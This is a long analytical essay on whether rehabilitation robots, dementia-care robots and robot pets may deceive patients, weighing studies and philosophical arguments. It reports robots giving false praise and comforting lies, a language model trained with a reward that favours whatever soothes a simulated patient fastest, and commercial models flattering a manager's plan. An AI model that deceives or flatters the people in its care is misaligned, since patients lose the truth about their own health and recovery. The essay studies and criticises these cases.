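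This is the best evidence that a hidden distortion can help patients. The later difference is large, but oddly, it appeared only after the training had stopped. The groups were small and their patients varied a great deal, as the researchers acknowledge, and the tests of everyday activities showed no significant difference. The trial also compared hidden amplification with no amplification, without a group that saw the amplified arm and knew about it, so it can't show that the secrecy contributed anything.

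### False praise from a robot

Shim and Arkin's *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (2016) tested whether a robot's false encouragement could help older people through a frustrating task. Thirty-four adults aged 58 to 95 sorted pills into weekly organisers, an exercise that therapists use with Parkinson's patients. While they sorted, a recorded voice read out strings of letters, stopped without warning and asked for the third letter from the end (Q in "L K H C Q T R").

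After each answer, a small humanoid robot, Nao, made a happy or a disappointed gesture. For half the participants, the gestures were always truthful. For the other half, once they had made more than two mistakes, the robot also reacted happily to wrong answers, about twice per person on average. Everyone also did the task without the robot, using a screen that flashed green or red.

Participants who received false praise rated the task as less frustrating, less rushed and less effortful, but they did not give more correct answers. They averaged 5.3 out of ten, against 6.6 for those who got honest feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

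Shim and Arkin conclude that the deception lowered frustration and increased engagement. The claim about frustration is plausible but weak, because they compared six ratings and the result for frustration (p = 0.044) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The claim about engagement is harder to accept, because people who received false praise said they had worked less hard. Someone who thinks they are doing well may stop trying to do better. This would be a serious drawback in rehabilitation, because Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, note that patients sometimes reduce their effort when a robot assists them.

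Participants found the robot's feedback more trustworthy than the screen's, and one mentioned "a sense of wanting to please the robot". A robot's false praise may therefore mislead people more effectively than a green light does.

Their opinions on robot deception were close to neutral. On a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement, 3 undecided and 5 strong agreement, they averaged 3.24 for the statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 for the statement that a robot should always be honest. Agreement rose slightly when they were asked about a specific setting. Firm opinions on both sides can also produce an average near 3, so a clinic could not infer that any particular patient would not mind being deceived.

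### Matthias's conditions applied

The four conditions in *Robot Lies in Health Care* give different verdicts on these machines.

Brewer's screen can meet the first condition if it works better than honest training, because a stronger hand is plainly in the interest of someone who wants to button a shirt again. If it doesn't work better, the patient gains nothing from being misled. Flattering displays deserve more suspicion, because a clinic also gains when patients see rising scores and keep booking sessions. The robot's praise may spare someone frustration, but praising a person who has put a tablet in the wrong compartment could lead to a wrong dose.

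The effect on autonomy is harder to judge. Recovery gives patients more control over their lives, and a false reading may make a woman freer if it helps her overcome a fear of failure that keeps her from a goal she has chosen. But another woman might stop at 2 newtons because her finger hurts or because she is saving her strength for walking practice. A screen that misleads her into producing 3 newtons overrides a decision that was hers to make. The robot measures 2 newtons from both women, so a therapist has to ask them why they stopped.

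If deception must do no harm, the first concern is overexertion. People normally stop when work feels too hard, and the experiments on effort suggest that a distorted display weakens this signal. The danger is small when a finger presses with 3 newtons, but it would be much greater if a clinic used the method on an injured shoulder or on the legs of a patient with heart disease. The software should therefore limit the real force, whatever it displays, and therapists should ask about pain and breathlessness as well as effort.

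Distortion can also leave patients with a false picture of their recovery. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute recommends it partly because long periods without improvement discourage patients, but a screen that hides each gain makes it look as if the patient isn't improving. She may conclude that therapy is failing and quit, or keep asking her husband to open jars she could now open herself. Exaggerating a patient's ability has the opposite risk. When the Barcelona software stopped helping, patients' scores with the weaker arm fell by 59 percent on average, back to where they had started. A patient who trusted the earlier scores might try to lift a full kettle with that arm. The machine could also mislead therapists, unless it keeps a separate record of the true figures for them to use when planning treatment or discharge.

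Misreporting effort can also cause distrust. Santa Clara University warns that deceiving older adults may leave them feeling betrayed. A patient who learns that the screen understated her strength for six weeks may ignore a later warning to stop because she is straining a tendon. She may also wonder what else her therapist has adjusted.

A hidden distortion fails the fourth condition, transparency. Since Matthias requires all four conditions, neither the concealed screen nor the robot's false praise is permissible in the form researchers tested. Ethics committee approval does not change this, because the patient is still unaware of the deception.

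### Whether the benefit needs the deception

A distorted screen makes the task harder because the patient must press with more force to bring the bar to the line, whether or not she knows about the scaling. It also hides the increase in force so that she is not put off by it, and only this effect depends on deception.

Brewer argues for secrecy because some patients avoid goals they see as increasingly difficult. This is plausible, but the same group found evidence that secrecy may not be necessary. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006) report in *Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment* that distortion changed people's movements even when the researchers had told them beforehand that it might occur. The changes also persisted when the display suddenly disappeared.

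Researchers in Quebec were similarly open with their participants. In *Altering visual feedback during reaching*, Dagenais, Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied 15 people with complex regional pain syndrome, which causes severe pain in a limb and often a fear of moving it, and 15 people without pain. A virtual arm moved either 1.5 times or two thirds as far as the real one. At the start of each session, the researchers told participants that the display would enlarge or reduce their movements, but not which. Both groups still adapted their movements to the display, though the patients tended to adapt less while they could see it.

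The researchers mainly hoped the distortion would ease the patients' pain, but it did not. The experiment also measured movement only within a session, so it can't show that openness preserves any long-term benefit. It does show that researchers can warn people about a distorted display and still get them to move differently. The Barcelona patients, by contrast, signed consent forms without being told that the software would amplify their movements, so they agreed to the research but could not consent to the deception.

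A machine can also raise the difficulty without misreporting the patient's effort. Its screen could show levels instead of a measured force, with a notice that the machine makes each level harder as the patient improves. Most people who play video games are used to this. In the 2016 trial, the software adjusted the difficulty to each patient's performance in both groups, and the group that saw its true movements had gained as much as the other group by the end of training. If seeing a number discourages a patient, the therapist could hide it and offer to show it on request.

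### Consent in advance

If some patients turn out to need concealed distortion, a clinic could ask for their consent beforehand, as researchers do in blinded drug trials. A therapist might explain that in some sessions the screen will show less force than the patient produces, that the software will always keep the real force within a safe limit, and that the patient will see the true results every Friday. The patient could withdraw consent at any time.

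Such an agreement largely meets the conditions on autonomy and transparency. It also limits the false picture of recovery to a few days and makes a sense of betrayal less likely. The agreement would have to be specific, because a general clause about "adjusted feedback" on the fourth page of a form would inform few patients. It works less well for flattery, because a patient who knows that the robot sometimes praises wrong answers can no longer learn much from its praise.

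Shim and Arkin cite placebos, treatments with no active ingredient, as a well-known case in which doctors deceive patients for their benefit. Placebos may also work without deception, although most doctors long assumed that patients had to believe they were taking a real drug. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues studied 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. They gave half of them pills, told them that the pills were inert, and explained that placebos had helped people in earlier trials. After three weeks, 59 percent of this group reported adequate relief, compared with 35 percent of those who received no pills.

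A larger trial by Anthony Lembo and colleagues (2021), with 262 patients, came closer to the choice a rehabilitation clinic faces. One group knew its pills were placebos. Another had agreed to take either a placebo or peppermint oil without knowing which. Patients who took placebos improved about equally in both groups, and more than patients who took no pills.

These results undermine the assumption that patients must believe something false to benefit from their expectations, but they don't transfer directly to a distorted screen. Patients in both trials rated their own symptoms, and those who knew they were getting nothing may have rated theirs more pessimistically. An open placebo also comes with an encouraging explanation, whereas a patient who learns that the screen understates her strength might press less hard to compensate. Researchers could test whether distortion still helps when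 patients know about it by giving one group hidden distortion, a second the same distortion with advance consent, and a third truthful feedback that emphasises progress, then measuring hand function several months later.

Advance consent is least reliable for some of the patients Brewer and Matsuoka most wanted to help, because a brain injury can impair memory and judgement as well as movement. The therapist would need to repeat the explanation to these patients and check that they understand it, and should use truthful feedback for any who do not.

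## A robot that lies to spare a patient distress

Most rehabilitation patients could understand the truth about a distorted screen if a therapist explained it, but someone with advanced dementia may forget a painful truth within minutes and feel the same shock on hearing it again. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero et al., 2024) asked members of the public about a robot that lies in such a case. In the study's scenario, a household robot helps care for Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Maria asks when her husband, Steven, will be home. Steven died about three years ago, but her illness keeps her from remembering. The robot tells her he will be home soon.

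### How people judged the lie to Maria

The researchers recruited 507 adults online and kept the answers of 498, whose average age was 37. Each person read one of three stories, written to match Danaher's three kinds of deception. One was the story about Maria. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday home. In the third, a shop robot complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, and a worried colleague finds someone else to carry it.

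| Story | Kind of deception | Called the robot deceptive | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | External state | 93 of 169 | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Secret filming | Hidden state | 117 of 161 | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Pretended soreness | Superficial state | 92 of 166 | 60.4 | −39.3 |

People rated the lie to Maria and the pretended soreness as almost equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie, so they evidently did not equate "deceptive" with "wrong". Approval of the lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many individuals must have disapproved of it.

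When the researchers asked how people would justify what the robot did, 64 of those who read about Maria said that the lie prevented harm, 34 said that it spared her feelings, and ten said that nothing could justify it. Of those who read about the filming, 38 offered a common justification, such as guarding against burglars, and 58 said there was no justification. Asking people to justify the robot's behavior probably inflated the number of justifications, but all three groups answered the same question, so the contrast between them is still informative.

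Whom people blamed also depended on which story they read. About 79 percent of those who read about Maria named no deceiver besides the robot. Only 20 percent of those who read about the filming did so, and most of the rest blamed the owner of the house. This is worrying for care homes, because somebody must have decided that Maria's robot could lie. If relatives blame only the robot, a home or a company could use it to tell lies that staff would have to answer for if they told them themselves.

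Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the settings may explain some of the differences. A reader may sympathise with a widow and resent a landlord, whatever the deception. The story about Maria also gives the robot few options. It states that she will probably ask again if the robot ignores her, and that the robot can't consult her doctor every time. It doesn't mention that the robot could invite her to talk about Steven. This left readers to compare a painful truth with a comforting lie, and one called lying "the least bad option". The story also ends before evening, so readers don't see whether Maria waits at the window when Steven doesn't come home.

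Most importantly, the participants were judging a lie to somebody else. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* describes a survey that asked people to imagine having dementia themselves. Most were uncomfortable with their main supporter letting them believe that a talking companion robot was human. People with a history of memory problems, or with a parent who had had dementia, felt much the same as everyone else. This deception differs from the lie about Steven, so the two results don't conflict, but people may not accept for themselves what they approve for Maria. In the interviews behind *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, one older person rejected a Pepper robot with a son's voice: "That would deceive me, I don't want that."

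### Risk and the age of the deceived person

People are less tolerant of a well-meant lie when a mistake could injure someone. Cruz, Chen and colleagues report three online surveys in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Pennsylvania State University ran them in early 2023 with 86, 82 and 78 American adults. In one scenario, the deceiver falsely praises an older adult who is learning to sort pills. In another, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into deep water, but doesn't intend to. In the others, the deceiver lets a child or a 70-year-old win a board game by playing badly or overlooking cheating. The deceiver was a person in the first survey and a robot in the other two. The last survey added videos of every scenario except the swimming lesson.

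| Share of answers that accepted deception | Person deceives | Robot deceives, text | Robot deceives, with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult sorting pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Child learning to swim | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| Older adult playing a game | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Child playing a game | 71% | 51% | 51% |

People who rejected all false praise for pill sorting most often gave the reason that a mistake could be fatal. Those who accepted deception in the game mostly said that it made the game more fun or had no serious consequences. Some people who opposed it found it insulting to let an older person win.

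The evidence on age is weaker. When the learner was calm and doing well, people were more willing to deceive the child in the pool than the older adult with the pills. In the text survey about robots, 29 percent accepted deception only for the child and 6 percent only for the older adult. But these scenarios differ in task as well as age. The game is a fairer test because both players do the same thing. In the game, results for children and older adults differed clearly in only two of nine comparisons, and in opposite directions. Cruz and colleagues also warn that incidental details, such as the word "game", could explain the apparent effect of risk.

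Maria's case is hard to place on a scale of risk. A lie about Steven has little effect on her treatment, but it could become dangerous if she went out in the dark to meet him.

### Therapeutic lies in dementia care

Human carers have long had to decide whether to lie to spare a patient distress. A therapeutic lie is an untruth told to a patient, usually one with dementia, for that patient's benefit. When Ian James and colleagues surveyed 112 English care staff in 2006, about 96 percent said they lied to residents. The figure does not show how often they lied or whether the lies helped.

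Carers do not always lie for the resident's sake. Cox and colleagues list saving time on explanations among the purposes of these lies, along with relieving stress and avoiding aggression. They describe a study of Norwegian nursing homes that classed white lies as "informal restraint", as it did threats, such as threatening to send a resident back to their room.

Guidance generally treats lying as a last resort. In Britain, a 2016 inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a charity, advised carers to start as close to the truth as possible and move away from it only to avoid unnecessary distress. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar ranking by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, which starts with distraction and redirection and ends with outright lies. Dresser would allow outright lies only to protect the person from physical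 or psychological harm.

A 2019 position paper from the medical advisory service of Germany's health insurers sets stricter conditions, according to *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (Kolb, 2026). The position paper considers "fictional worlds" for people with dementia, such as a bus stop where no bus ever comes. It accepts them only if they relieve distress or improve wellbeing for a particular person in a particular situation, nothing else suitable is available, and the main aim is not to save staff work. It rejects standard schemes for all residents and asks staff to keep reviewing each case.

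Wang and colleagues note that carers and researchers usually decide such rules on behalf of people with dementia. An exception is a 2011 study in which Anne Day and colleagues interviewed people with dementia, who found lies acceptable if they were in the best interests of the person being lied to.

A carer can often avoid choosing between telling Maria that Steven is dead and telling her that he is coming. One way is to respond to the feeling behind her question, which may be loneliness, or unease because it is getting dark and he always came home at this hour. The carer might say, "You're thinking about Steven. Tell me about him," which takes that feeling seriously without claiming that he is alive. Dementia specialists call this validation. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) lists validation as one of four kinds of reply it suggests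 to people practising with a simulated patient.

The robot can distract Maria by changing the subject, for example by asking her to help lay the table. It can also give a non-committal reply, which neither confirms nor corrects what she believes, but the wording needs care. "I haven't heard from him today" is literally true but misleading, because it implies that he might call. "Tell me about him" leaves her false belief in place but doesn't add to it.

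These replies don't always work. Maria may insist on knowing whether Steven is coming, and someone who notices that a carer keeps changing the subject may feel slighted. The stage of the illness also matters. Cox and colleagues report that advice for early dementia favours helping people stay oriented, for example by telling them the date and who their relatives are, but that the same corrections can cause distress later in the illness.

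### Language models that meet false beliefs

Researchers have begun to train language models for such conversations. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a carer, using conversations with a dementia patient simulated by another model. They intend the carer model as a practice partner for students. Of their 1,200 scenarios, 216 involve a patient looking for an absent or dead relative. The carer model's instructions list ten strategies, including redirection, non-committal replies, gentle correction and "therapeutic fibbing".

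After each reply, software rates the simulated patient's distress from 0 to 3, using signs such as crying or smiling. The model's reward is the rating before the reply minus the rating after it. If Maria is crying (3) and "He'll be home soon" makes her smile (0), the model earns 3 points, while a truthful reply that leaves her crying earns none. This part of the training favours whatever soothes her fastest, whether or not it is true.

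Other parts of the design discourage easy lies. A separate judge model deducts points for uncritical agreement with the patient. Before rescaling, the distress rewards also add up to the distress at the start of the conversation minus the distress at the end, so a lie that calms Maria earns no net reward if she is just as upset again a few replies later. But the conversations last at most ten turns, and a real patient might not become upset until two hours later.

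The trained model broke safety rules, for example by endorsing something dangerous, in 2.1 percent of test conversations, compared with 8.9 percent for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. None of the main scores measures how often a model lied. Every patient was simulated, so the experiment can't show whether real patients would be better off.

Models may also give inconsistent judgments of the same lie. In *Incoherent by Design*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models whether a child was right to tell a dying mother with dementia that her dead husband was at the grocery store. They compared each model's answers to different wordings of the question. Seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted when the wordings concerned moral duties, and one of nine did when they concerned consequences. These numbers are very small, and the researchers defined conflict broadly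 enough to include two hedged answers that differ mainly in the factors they base the decision on. But a robot that answers Maria freely each evening could still tell her different things on different days.

Staff may also ask a model whether to deceive residents. Kolb put five questions about fake bus stops to four commercial models, five times each, and had one of the models score the answers for ethical quality on a seven-point scale. Answers to a neutral question averaged between 5.2 and 7.0. When the questioner claimed to be an experienced ward manager whose team supported the idea, and asked for help setting up a stop, the averages ranged from 0.2 to 4.0. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because someone who asks for help with a plan has not asked the model to assess it. But a manager who has already decided to deceive residents may therefore hear the fewest objections.

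### Therapeutic privilege and its limits

Therapeutic privilege is too narrow to give robots a legal excuse for protective lies. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, an American court required doctors to disclose significant risks but let them withhold information when disclosure would threaten the patient's wellbeing so badly that it was medically unwise. Doctors could not stay silent merely because the truth might lead the patient to refuse treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court recognised a similar exception for information whose disclosure a doctor reasonably believes would seriously harm the patient's health, and warned doctors not to abuse it.

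The American Medical Association's ethics code is stricter. It treats withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent as unacceptable except in emergencies. It also encourages doctors to find out in advance how patients want to receive medical information, so that those who would rather not hear the details can say so.

The privilege covers only withholding information, so it does not permit a doctor, or a doctor's robot, to say something false. It also requires a judgement that disclosure would cause a particular patient serious harm, beyond upsetting them. A manufacturer that programs a robot to hide bad news from everyone over 80 has not made that judgement about any individual patient.

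### "Am I all right?"

A 78-year-old man in a care home has no dementia and wears a wristband that sends his pulse to a bedside robot. At two in the morning, the software detects a fast, uneven heartbeat. This may be atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, or the strap may be loose. The software alerts the night nurse, as it should regardless of what the robot tells the man. He is awake and asks the robot, "Am I all right?"

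| Kind of reply | What the robot says |
|---|---|
| Full answer | "Your heartbeat is irregular. It may be atrial fibrillation, which can lead to a stroke." |
| Gentle true answer | "Your heartbeat looks uneven. I can't tell why, so I've asked the nurse to check. Do you have any pain, or trouble breathing?" |
| Referral | "The nurse is coming to talk to you." |
| Silence | Nothing |
| False reassurance | "Yes, you're fine. Go back to sleep." |

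The full answer respects the man's right to know, but it may suggest more than a wristband can establish. It also gives him a frightening possibility to think about before anyone has checked the reading. If he asks what could cause an uneven heartbeat, the robot should tell him, because he has chosen to hear it.

Referring the resident to a nurse is honest and passes the conversation to someone who can examine him. But a referral alone leaves his question unanswered. He will guess that something is wrong, and the nurse may be busy with another resident for twenty minutes.

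Silence is worse, because the patient has asked a direct question. He may take silence to mean that the robot has found nothing, or that the news is too bad to tell him.

False reassurance might let him sleep, but it could also stop him from mentioning tightness in his chest, because the robot that measures his heart has just told him he is fine. If the nurse then arrives with a heart monitor, he will learn that the robot lied, and he may doubt its next reassurance.

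The gentle true answer is the best of the five. The robot tells him what it has measured, admits what it doesn't know and brings in the nurse. It also asks about symptoms, which is useful because chest pain or breathlessness would make this an emergency. If he lived alone, the robot would need to call a relative or a medical helpline instead of a nurse, and it could tell him so just as calmly.

The best argument for the lie is that fear can itself do harm. It makes the heart beat faster, and a man woken by three false alarms in a week may sleep badly or take off the wristband. These are good reasons to reduce false alarms and choose gentle words, but they don't justify telling him he is fine, because a gentle, truthful answer avoids most of the fear without the risk of falsely reassuring him. The nurse might reasonably leave the subject of strokes until a doctor can discuss treatment in the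 morning, as long as the man knows there is more to discuss and can ask to hear it sooner.

Dementia would not make the false reassurance acceptable. Dreiman's guidance from Santa Clara University, *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit*, rules out deception whenever the answer could greatly affect a person's care, however impaired the person is. In one example, Charlotte is 95, has lost much of her mental capacity and needs an operation. Her robot must not deceive her about it, even if honest answers might lead her to refuse. When little depends on the answer, Dreiman would still allow deception only rarely, and only for people with low cognitive ability. By this standard, a robot must not lie about a worrying heartbeat, but Maria's question about Steven might qualify for the exception.

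### The case for allowing the lie

Much of the argument for honesty in medicine is that patients need the truth to make decisions, such as what to do about a tumour. Maria has nothing to decide about Steven, and she can't remember that he died for long enough to mourn him and recover. If the robot corrects her every evening, she suffers the shock of his death each time as if it were the first, and gains nothing from it.

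A strict ban on lies could also harm Maria in less obvious ways. If the robot talked freely about everything except Steven, she might guess what its evasions meant. If a nurse had just told her that Steven was at the shops and the robot then said he was dead, she would be grieving and confused about whom to believe.

In *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017), Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue more generally that robots need to be able to deceive. People tell harmless untruths to be kind and to keep conversations going, and they think a robot that can't do the same will never fit into human company. Speakers normally follow standing norms, such as telling the truth, but a deceiver also has a goal that takes priority over those norms, which Isaac and Bridewell call an ulterior motive. To pursue it, the deceiver needs a theory of mind, an idea of what the listener believes and wants. They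 conclude that ethics should judge the motive and not simply whether the words are true. By that standard, a robot would be acting well if it lied to Maria to spare her grief, but not if it lied to sell her something. The people who defended Maria's robot in the survey reasoned similarly.

This account explains well why some lies are kind, and it shows that a sociable robot may need the ability to deceive. It does not settle when a care home should let the robot deceive someone who cannot object. Motives are also hard to check, because the same words can serve different goals. "He'll be home soon" may ease Maria's fear, or it may keep her in her chair while one nurse looks after two floors. The robot's makers and the care home set its goal.

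A defender could partly answer this objection by asking people in advance. Someone newly diagnosed with dementia could record whether she would want comforting untruths later, and about which subjects. Her earlier wishes could not settle everything, because she may come to want something different. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, cites advice from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics that neither past nor present wishes should automatically take precedence. But her earlier wishes would still be better evidence of what she wants than strangers' survey answers.

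### The case against

A robot has to decide whether a patient is ill enough for a lie to be kind, and the patient's question may not reveal this. Dreiman describes two 85-year-olds who each ask an AI assistant when their mother is coming to visit. Sam has dementia and has forgotten that she died decades ago. Sally remembers that her mother is dead and is joking or testing the assistant. A comforting lie might spare Sam some grief, but it would insult Sally.

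A carer who has known Sally for years would recognise that she was joking. Software could consult her medical record, but a diagnosis doesn't establish how competent someone is at a given moment. Nordgren points out that people with dementia may be competent at some things and not at others, and that their competence changes over time. Maria might be confused at dusk but clear-headed the next morning, when she could remember the funeral and want to talk about it. Nordgren agrees with an earlier writer, Søren Holm, that no set of rules can relieve carers of the duty to assess each person themselves.

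Software that lies too readily also misleads more people than a carer who does, because a company can install it in thousands of rooms. If 10,000 residents asked about a dead relative each week, and the software wrongly judged 3 percent of them unable to cope with the truth, it would lie to 300 people a week without good reason. The company could find the fault in its records and correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with the habits of thousands of carers. But someone has to look for the fault, because residents who believe the lie will not complain.

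Lies may also replace staff time. Sitting with Maria and talking about Steven takes a carer ten minutes, while a robot can tell a lie in seconds. A home that is short of staff would be tempted to use the robot to save staff time, which the German conditions forbid. The lie may not save much time for long. Cox and colleagues note that therapeutic lies can lose their effect with use, so that carers need new ones. A robot would then have to invent new stories about Steven and keep them consistent with what the staff and family have told her.

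A robot also has less excuse for lying than a tired nurse. It can ask Maria about Steven for the fortieth time as patiently as the first, and offer her a photograph or some music every time. Much of the pressure on human carers to lie comes from having too little time, and a robot could ease that shortage without lying.

Nordgren adds a reason to hold technology to a stricter standard. He ranks ways to overcome a patient's refusal of care, from clear information to force, and places deception just before coercion because the person neither knows about it nor consents to it. He thinks such pressure can sometimes be right for food, washing or medicine, which people need for survival, health or hygiene. Assistive devices are usually optional, so carers should be slower to pressure patients into using them. Nordgren is writing about patients who refuse a device, but a similar argument applies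 to a device that deceives. A home can take a companion robot out of Maria's room if she keeps asking it questions that it cannot answer both kindly and truthfully.

These objections are weaker against a robot that follows a plan made by people who know Maria than against one that decides for itself when to lie. Her carers and family could agree that when she asks about Steven, the robot first invites her to talk about him, then offers tea or music, and calls a carer if she is still upset. If they decide that only an untruth will calm her, the plan could include one approved sentence for that question, with the approver's name and a review date. The robot would use that sentence instead of composing its own, and would never use it to answer questions about her health. Staff need time to write and update such a plan, and a home that can't spare that time should not let its robot lie.

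## Robot pets taken for living animals

A robot pet can give someone with dementia a false belief without speaking. Care-home residents have tried to feed robot cats, asked staff to let the cats out and worried that the cats were ill. Homes buy these robots because they seem to calm and cheer residents. Critics object that much of this comfort depends on residents mistaking a machine for an animal.

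### Paro and its cheaper rivals

Paro is a robot modelled on a baby harp seal. It coos, blinks, wags its back flippers and turns towards a voice. The sociologist Sherry Turkle describes how it responds differently to gentle and rough stroking. Its charger, which plugs into its mouth, looks like a baby's dummy. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, chose a seal partly because few people have handled one, so most people can't easily compare the robot with the real animal.

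Paro costs about 6,000 euros, according to *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023). The Joy for All robot cats and dogs cost 110 to 130 euros and seem to affect people with dementia in similar ways. They purr or bark, turn their heads and roll onto their backs, but they can't walk. Older people in the United States have received more than 20,000 of them.

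The FDA regulates Paro as a medical device but does not regulate the Joy for All pets. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), an opinion piece by a dog lover who considers such robots impostors, reports that Tombot wants FDA approval for its robot dog, Jennie. Approval would provide some information about Jennie's safety and effects, but no guidance on what staff should tell the people who hold it.

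### Which cues suggest life

The review by Wang and colleagues covers 26 studies of 21 robots and 558 people with dementia. Some of the robots imitated a living body by seeming to breathe, blinking or having a simulated heartbeat. Others seemed to want company, for example by rolling over to invite a tickle. Many had the large eyes and rounded faces that make people want to look after babies. The studies also recorded what residents made of particular cues:

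| What the robot did | What a resident took it to mean |
|---|---|
| A robot cat purred | It had been worried and was calming down |
| A robot cat rolled onto its back | It was in pain or needed help to sit up |
| A robot cat never walked or jumped | It was injured |
| A robot animal lay still, switched off | It was sick |
| Paro cooed and looked at a man | It liked him |
| A baby-like robot cried | It was hungry |

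These residents took signs of a machine, such as stillness and an inability to walk, for illness and injury. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately keep some machine-like features so that people can tell the robot isn't alive. The table suggests this won't work for everyone, because a person who already believes the cat is alive can explain its failings in ways that fit that belief.

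Such remarks don't prove that anyone was deceived. People without dementia also talk to machines, and some residents were clearly playing along. One man sang to Paro that he loved it, then scratched its tummy and said its batteries were in there. A woman pitied a robot cat for its two broken legs and added, "Good job it's not real!" The review could not establish which cues cause false beliefs. Its evidence came mostly from carers and researchers, who had to guess what residents were thinking.

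Wang and colleagues distinguish people who knowingly suspend disbelief from people who form a quick impression that slower reasoning never corrects. Dementia can shift someone from one state to the other. In one Swedish study, a participant recognised a robot cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others.

Suppose a resident called Ingrid finds Paro's switch on Monday and calls it a clever toy. On Tuesday she strokes it, tells it about her day and asks a nurse for some fish to give it. Any account of whether robot pets deceive people has to cover both responses.

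### Sparrow's objection

In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the most important benefits of a robot pet depend on mistaking it, consciously or not, for a real animal. He was writing about AIBO, a robot dog that Sony advertised as having "real emotions and instincts". Sparrow accepts that contact with animals makes people happier and can lower their blood pressure, but he says owners must "systematically delude themselves" about their relationship with a robot to gain much from it. He thinks people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that makers act wrongly when they encourage the delusion.

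A duty to see the world accurately can't bind Ingrid on Tuesday, when she is unable to fulfil it. Sparrow's view is more persuasive as a claim about what makes a life go well. A man whose only friend is secretly paid to visit him may be perfectly happy, yet few people would want to change places with him. Sparrow's later paper *Robots in aged care* takes this approach, judging care by objective parts of welfare, such as respect and recognition, which he argues robots cannot provide. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, add that friends and pets engage us partly because they have needs of their own, which are often inconvenient, whereas an owner can switch a robot off.

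The objection implies that only Ingrid's comfort on Monday is a real benefit, although she strokes the same seal and relaxes on both days. This is hard to accept for simple relief, since being less frightened is good whatever the cause. It is easier to accept for companionship, because on Tuesday Ingrid wrongly thinks the seal is glad to see her. A care home can therefore truthfully say that Paro calms her, but it should not say that Paro has given her a friend.

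Sparrow's argument also depends on the factual claim that people get the main benefits of a robot pet only if they mistake it for a living animal. The Los Angeles Times' *Dog vs. Machine* (2008) reports a Saint Louis University study in which the robot dog AIBO and a living dog relieved nursing-home residents' loneliness about equally well. Sparrow thought that AIBO's plastic body made people unlikely to believe it was alive. If he was right, the residents probably benefited without making that mistake, although the people who came with the dogs may also have helped.

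A larger Australian trial by Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) compared a working Paro, a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, and usual care among 415 care-home residents with dementia. The working robot held residents' attention better than the switched-off one, but the trial found no clear difference between the two in pleasure or agitation. Lifelike movement may therefore matter less for comfort than Paro's makers suppose. The trial can't settle the question, because a resident may also mistake a motionless furry toy for a sleeping animal.

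### Danaher's reply

Danaher disputes the assumption that a robot's feelings must be fake, arguing against Turkle, who holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Turkle describes a woman who was depressed because her son had abandoned her. The woman decided that Paro was depressed too and tried to comfort it. Turkle worries that people in such relationships believe in a mutual bond that doesn't exist.

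Danaher argues that behaviour is the best evidence of feelings, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. His own partner, for example, can know that he loves her only from what he says and does. He argues that other evidence, such as having a brain, should not outweigh behaviour. If a person who acted normally turned out to have very little brain tissue, nobody would dismiss their affection as fake. On this view, if a robot's behaviour consistently and completely matches that of someone who cares, people are justified in treating its care as genuine. The view leaves open what feelings are.

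The argument is weaker for a machine whose workings we know. An engineer can explain Paro's coo as a stored sound triggered by a touch sensor, without assuming that Paro feels anything. A dog's whimper is better evidence of feeling because dogs have nervous systems much like ours. A complete mechanical explanation of a sound is a good reason not to treat it as a sign of distress, though Danaher regards this preference for biology as unjustified.

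Paro doesn't meet Danaher's standard. He expects people to check whether the rest of a robot's behaviour fits the signal it gives. Paro never eats, and it doesn't come to find Ingrid when she cries in another room. Danaher would call its affection incomplete, which in his view is different from false. On Monday Ingrid can make these checks herself and concludes that Paro is a machine. The theory doesn't help her on Tuesday, when she needs it, because she can't make the checks.

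Ethical behaviourism also addresses only part of the complaint. It may bear on whether Paro feels anything, but Ingrid also believes that Paro is a seal, which is false however much it behaves like one.

### Coeckelbergh's appropriate responses

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh challenges three complaints: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be something they are not. He dismisses the first because robots have no intentions. He argues that the second relies on a fairly recent Romantic idea that real emotions express an inner self, and that people happily respond to invented characters in films. The third, he says, assumes a sharp line between reality and appearance. In his view, a robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and neither appearance is obviously the true one.

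He proposes that emotional responses should be appropriate to the situation, whether or not they are authentic. People and robots would have to learn what is appropriate through experience, since nobody can write the rules in advance. He also accuses critics of paternalism for telling people who enjoy a robot's company that their experience is an illusion. Even so, he advises today's designers to avoid robots that lead to accusations of deception if they want people to trust them.

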